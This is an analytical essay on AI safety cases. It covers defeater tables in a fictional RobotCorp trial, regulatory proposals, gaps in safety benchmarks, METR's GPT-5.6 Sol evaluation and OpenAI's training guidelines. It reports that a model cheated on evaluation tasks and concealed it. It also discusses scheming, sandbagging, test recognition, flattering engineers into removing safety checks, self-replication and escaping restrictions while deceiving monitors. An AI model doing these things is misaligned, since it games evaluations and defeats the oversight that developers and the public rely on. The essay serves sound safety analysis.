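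A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use an AI agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software. The team started from a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm inside Google by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its operators do not share. Google DeepMind reasoned that causing such harm would require both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and basic "situational awareness", a model's understanding of its own circumstances and oversight. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 did not have both.

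RobotCorp could not reuse this case unchanged. It covered Google's own workplaces, with Google's oversight. Barrett and colleagues also take the case's "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit is $10 million. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give customers safety application conditions, which state the assumptions under which a claim about the model holds. Makers of safety-critical components in other industries already do this.

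The team's top claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team divides the 1 in 10,000 limit into 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice and 1 in 40,000 each for mistakes and scheming.

They found defeaters in four ways:

- checking whether each step of the positive account was valid and sound;
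- reviewing the defeaters that came with Google DeepMind's case;
- holding a group brainstorm;
- drafting the new case under rules that require writers to justify each step.

They also looked for simplifications that were untrue but accurate enough to be useful. They tested four candidates from the earlier case, including the assumption that stealth is equivalent in humans and AI systems. None qualified. Three lacked evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

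### What the defeater table records

The table lists 18 defeaters, of which 11 concern inability, 4 concern control measures and 3 concern the structure of the argument. Each entry gives the claim under attack, the objection, its status and its severity. These are seven of them, in simpler words:

| Target | Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm requires "basic situational awareness" | The term is too vague to settle what would satisfy the claim | Open | Moderate |
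| The model lacks stealth and awareness | It may recognise a test and change its behaviour | Open | High for the inability argument |
| The model does not have both abilities | The evidence for both comes from the same kind of test | Open, acknowledged | High |
| The model's stealth falls short of humans' | Human scores vary widely, and the comparison reverses on two of five tasks | Open, acknowledged | Moderate |
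| The stealth tests apply to the agent in use | Tools, memory and accumulated context may add to its stealth | Open, acknowledged | High |
| The probability is below 1 in 10,000 | Nobody has derived the figure or assessed confidence in it | Open | Moderate |
| The team has identified all residual risks | Employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they use the agent | Open | High, and more evidence cannot solve it |

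The severity column separates problems the team could fix from those it could not. A better definition of "basic situational awareness" would close the first gap, but no test before deployment could establish how every employee will behave after months of working with the agent.

Going by the statuses in the full table, 17 of the 18 defeaters are still open, and the remaining one targets an assumption that Barrett and colleagues had withdrawn. They explain that an open defeater means the case needs more evidence or argument, not that it will fail. They have not yet gathered the evidence for the new control measures or calculated how much confidence the whole case deserves. They also kept the inability argument in the draft while describing it as flawed, an inconsistency they acknowledge and plan to remove.

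The draft's probabilities do not yet add up either. It allows 1 in 40,000 for all scheming, then uses the same figure for harm through product code alone. This leaves no allowance for an agent that schemes by attacking RobotCorp's other systems. The team notes that it still has to divide the allowance between the two routes.

The negative account changed the decision. RobotCorp's chief executive had wanted to know whether to deploy the agent, but the team could not make an adequate case for deployment, so it asked instead whether to pay for further controls and evidence. This is the trial's most encouraging result, although the company is fictional and the method's developer took part in the research. The trial shows that people can use the method, but not that it leads to safer decisions.

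### Is the table more than a better exclusion list?

Listing a defeater acknowledges a challenge to a claim that the authors still want to make, whereas listing an exclusion withdraws the claim. If RobotCorp declared sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on tests) out of scope, readers would learn only that the company promised nothing about it. The defeater table links sandbagging to the claims about stealth and awareness, so readers can see which conclusions to doubt if the model does recognise tests.

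The table is incomplete, however. After compiling it, Barrett and colleagues compared the case with advice from the UK's National Protective Security Authority on employees who betray their organisations. The comparison suggested that an AI agent might manipulate honest employees, help malicious ones become more skilled, or give an outsider access to company data. None of the 18 entries describes these threats. The team had assigned misuse to a separate safety case, but they admit that this might have been a poor choice in a real project.

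The structure of the argument can be more helpful than the table for classifying a new threat. The case divides all harm into harm with and without human malice, then divides the second group into scheming and mistakes. For example, an agent that secretly wants to weaken a safety check might flatter an engineer into removing it. The table doesn't mention flattery, but the threat belongs under scheming because the engineer means no harm and the agent hides its aim.

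The sorting rule is harder to apply when threats mix. If a resentful employee and a scheming agent sabotage a robot together, the rule assigns the incident to its dominant cause, but the team has not tested the rule on such mixtures. Sorting a threat also does not show that the argument can deal with it. The malice and mistakes branches contain no argument yet, because the team left them to other safety cases that it did not write.

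A defeater table is more useful than an exclusion list, mainly because it records how each problem affects the argument, but it is no more complete. Completeness requires dividing the harms exhaustively and giving each branch an argument that covers more than the anticipated threats.

Barrett and colleagues also ask the decision-maker to list the parts of the safety case they do not understand, and to record how well they grasp each one and whether the decision depends on it. A chief executive may need to know only a test's result, not how the test works. But if approval depends on an assumption she cannot explain, she must resolve the problem, justify relying on someone else's judgement, or withhold approval. The team designed tests of this understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

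People who overlook a threat when writing a safety case may overlook it again when they look for the case's defeaters. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write a competing "risk case", so that a regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave, who proposed risk cases in his review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod crash to make assessors concentrate on possible failures. A second team would probably find more defeaters, but it could not show that it had found them all.

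### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require more than a list of weaknesses. They say developers who rely on evaluations should publish their assumptions, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts.

Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions behind evaluations of an existing model, which resemble premises of the inability argument. Evaluators assume that they have considered every relevant route to harm, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that the tests have brought out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people, for instance by testing a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public version. For harm by AI systems acting on their own, they see no clear way to justify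 the assumptions about proxy tasks and full abilities, and they expect it to be much harder to justify the assumption that every relevant route to harm has been considered.

Forecasts about future models need more assumptions. Developers often look for precursor abilities, such as basic programming, that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. This works only if the dangerous ability cannot develop without the precursor, and if the precursor appears early enough in training for someone to notice it first. If a company tests its model each time it doubles the computing power used in training, and both abilities appear between two tests, the warning comes too late. Barnett and Thiergart find that nobody can rigorously justify either assumption at present.

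The list of assumptions is "non-exhaustive", but its first assumption covers whatever the evaluators forgot. A developer who writes "we assume that we have considered every route to serious harm" turns an unstated assumption into a claim that critics can challenge. If someone finds another route, the developer can't reply that the evaluation never claimed to be comprehensive.

The proposal is controversial mainly because Barnett and Thiergart would let regulators halt development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They consider several of these assumptions impossible to justify at present, so the rule might stop a great deal of work even if no test had revealed a danger. They answer that when a test's assumptions are unjustified, its result supports no conclusion beyond the test itself.

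*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible "Validity Case". Organisations would have to support their claims, rely on them only as far as the evidence warrants, and give others an effective way to challenge and correct them. The evidence required would depend on how severe and reversible an error is and what the alternatives are. Organisations could sometimes be justified in acting before every other explanation has been ruled out. This flexibility seems sensible for a tool that sorts job applications, since an employer can review a bad decision. It helps less with the catastrophes that concern Barnett and Thiergart, because these may be irreversible.

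### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) makes a related criticism of the frameworks in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set out how they will handle severe risks. The review appeared in a MIRI series, but the three reviewers speak only for themselves. They compare frontier development to crossing a minefield, where people have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and survive the ones they still cannot detect. In their judgement, the frameworks do best at the first task and largely neglect the third.

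The clearest example Collman and colleagues give is Anthropic's framework of March 2025. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. Anthropic also promised a compelling case that the threats it left unevaluated posed no substantial risk. Collman and colleagues object that ignorance of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small. They would have accepted an argument that the risk of catastrophe from persuasion was below a stated percentage.

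Collman and colleagues also object to wording that treats test results as facts about a model. Where Google DeepMind refers to models that "pose" severe risks, they insert "we assess to" before "pose". The difference matters because a test may have missed an ability. They want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the risk that remains, including risks the companies have not identified.

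None of the five companies seems to have published a direct reply. They could argue that frameworks have since become more explicit. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the version in the review, requires the risks it tracks to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI lists other areas, including sandbagging and long-range autonomy, that need more research before they qualify. It also says it will handle persuasion outside the framework, through measures such as limits on political campaigning.

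This is a better negative guarantee than silence, because a reader can apply the criteria to a new threat. But the requirement that a risk be "measurable" also supports the criticism, because it excludes from tracking any severe risk that nobody can measure yet, even though being hard to measure does not make a risk less likely.

Another reply to the demand for numbers is that nobody has good data on the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, so a precise figure may overstate what developers know. Nobody derived RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 10,000, for example. Collman and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that even a guess gives critics something to challenge. The RobotCorp team did record the missing derivation as a defeater, so publishing a number can expose weak reasoning. It can also mislead readers who see the number without the defeater, so developers should publish both.

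The best reply may be that developers do not have to foresee every failure if they can detect failures early and limit the damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, created new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This approach works when the first failure is small and visible. Collman and colleagues worry most about a first failure that is catastrophic or that the model hides, which this approach does not address.

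### Blind spots in safety benchmarks

Many evaluations use benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks meant to measure safety and sorts them by whether researchers are aware of the risk being tested and whether they understand it from evidence.

| Type of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
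|---|---|---|
| Known knowns: verified risks that researchers monitor | 170 (81%) | Fixed prompts that try to defeat a model's safeguards |
| Known unknowns: expected behaviour they do not yet understand | 33 (16%) | Automated searches for new prompts of this kind |
| Unknown knowns: documented problems that safety tests tend to overlook | 5 (2%) | Data in use that differ from the training data |
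| Unknown unknowns: behaviour that nobody had foreseen | 2 (1%) | Herding among several AI agents |

The imbalance is partly unavoidable, because researchers need to know roughly what they are looking for before they can write a fixed test. It becomes dangerous when people treat a high score as evidence of safety in general. The third row is the easiest to improve, since researchers in other areas of machine learning have already documented the problems.

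Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark include a section on the risks it covers and excludes, along with its assumptions about deployment. For example, a benchmark that tests single prompts should state that it does not cover manipulation over several turns of conversation. The review counts 72 benchmarks (34 per cent) that explicitly specify "the risks they uncover". The phrase is ambiguous, but the surrounding discussion of blind spots suggests that it means risks the benchmarks do not cover.

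Even a benchmark that covers the right risk may not indicate how often harm will occur. In 166 of the 210 benchmarks, the only or main result is a simple proportion, such as the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer. Suppose two chatbots have the same benchmark score because each gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of dangerous requests. If the first receives such a request in every 1,000 conversations and the second in every 10,000, the first will give about 20 harmful answers per million conversations and the second about 2. Also, only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinctions on principled grounds.

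The matrix of known and unknown risks helps researchers decide where to look next, but it cannot show how many unknown risks there are. Someone choosing a benchmark will usually learn more from the section on exclusions.

### How METR states the limits of an evaluation

METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates frontier models, set out unusually clear limits in its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time people would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time, not how long the AI can run (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

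The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it exploited its submissions to learn about hidden tests. As METR (2026) reports, the estimate depends heavily on how the evaluators treat these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
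| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None stated |

The upper end of the second interval is about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. If METR had published only the standard result of 11.3 hours, the figure would have looked ordinary, and readers might not have realised how much it depended on one scoring rule.

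METR still concludes that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and does not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It bases this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is weaker than a successful measurement would have been, but because METR discloses it, readers would know to reconsider the conclusion if the model had departed sharply from the trend or if OpenAI's scores were misleading.

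METR also states in the post that the tests mainly measured what the model can do, not whether it shares its developers' aims. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and concealment, because this suggests that the company would notice worse behaviour too. But METR in effect gives a defeater for this reassurance, warning that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying because it might have learned to hide them.

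METR also states the limits on its independence. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. It therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A reader concerned about a different threat may still have to infer whether the evaluation covers it. An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, makes this easier by naming the two threats to which its finding of low risk applies: automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. A reader worried about biological weapons can tell that the finding does not cover them.

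### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. They recommend, for example, that developers penalise models for exploiting flaws in a test and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity.

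OpenAI limits the guidelines to this stage of training and excludes internal use and public release. This boundary is easy to apply, but a model may carry a fault from training into use. The company also calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), a commentator writes that full implementation would greatly improve on current practice but might not be enough.

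The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 showed that OpenAI's test agents were not isolated as assumed. If a safety case had stated this isolation as an assumption, reviewers could have identified every conclusion that depended on it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their restricted environments. It also uses several layers of protection so that one failure need not lead to harm, but the benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. A model that could both escape its restrictions and deceive its monitor would defeat two layers at once, so a safety case should include the developer's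 evidence against that combination.
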